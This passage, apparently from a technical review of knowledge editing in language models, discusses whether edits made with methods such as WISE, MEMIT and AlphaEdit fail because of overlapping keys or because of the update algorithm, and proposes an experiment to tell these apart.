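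WISE stores edits in a copy of some of the model's weights. This protects the original facts whenever WISE routes a prompt correctly, but edits in the copy can still interfere with one another. In the image-recognition test by Nikandrou and colleagues, however, WISE with text-based routing retained somewhat more of the earliest edits than of the latest. If new edits had mainly overwritten old ones, it should have retained fewer of the earliest. Poor routing or poor learning of each edit would explain this result better.

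Nikandrou and colleagues also tested whether a model could use what it learned from an edit. For example, a model that has learned to recognize a nadaswaram in a photograph should be able to name the region where people play this instrument at weddings. All the methods, including those that store edits separately, did poorly on such questions even after a single edit, so overlap with other edits cannot explain the failure. The edit linked an image to a name but not to what the model already knew about the instrument.

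### Separating overlap from the algorithm

The damage to neighboring subjects is the clearest evidence that overlap is a cause. It remains even when AlphaEdit and REVIVE prevent general collapse, and it affects the facts whose keys should be most similar. The link between key width and survival at 10,000 edits would be more specific evidence for superposition, because it concerns a shortage of dimensions rather than shared properties, but it comes from four models and one set of runs.

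The results of RECT and MOSE suggest that the update algorithm contributes to collapse. Both methods prevented much of the collapse in at least some models without separating any keys, so overlap that leads to collapse under MEMIT need not do so under another update rule. The failure in Gemma 2 also appears to come from a mismatch between the formula and the model's design.

AlphaEdit's improvement over MEMIT could come from its projection or from its penalties for disturbing earlier edits and for making large changes. An experiment could separate these explanations by running the same objective with AlphaEdit's projection, with a random projection onto equally many dimensions, and with no projection. If the model tolerated as many edits without a projection, the penalties would explain the improvement. If only AlphaEdit's own projection worked, that would suggest that the choice of directions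 matters, and therefore that the overlap between keys does too.
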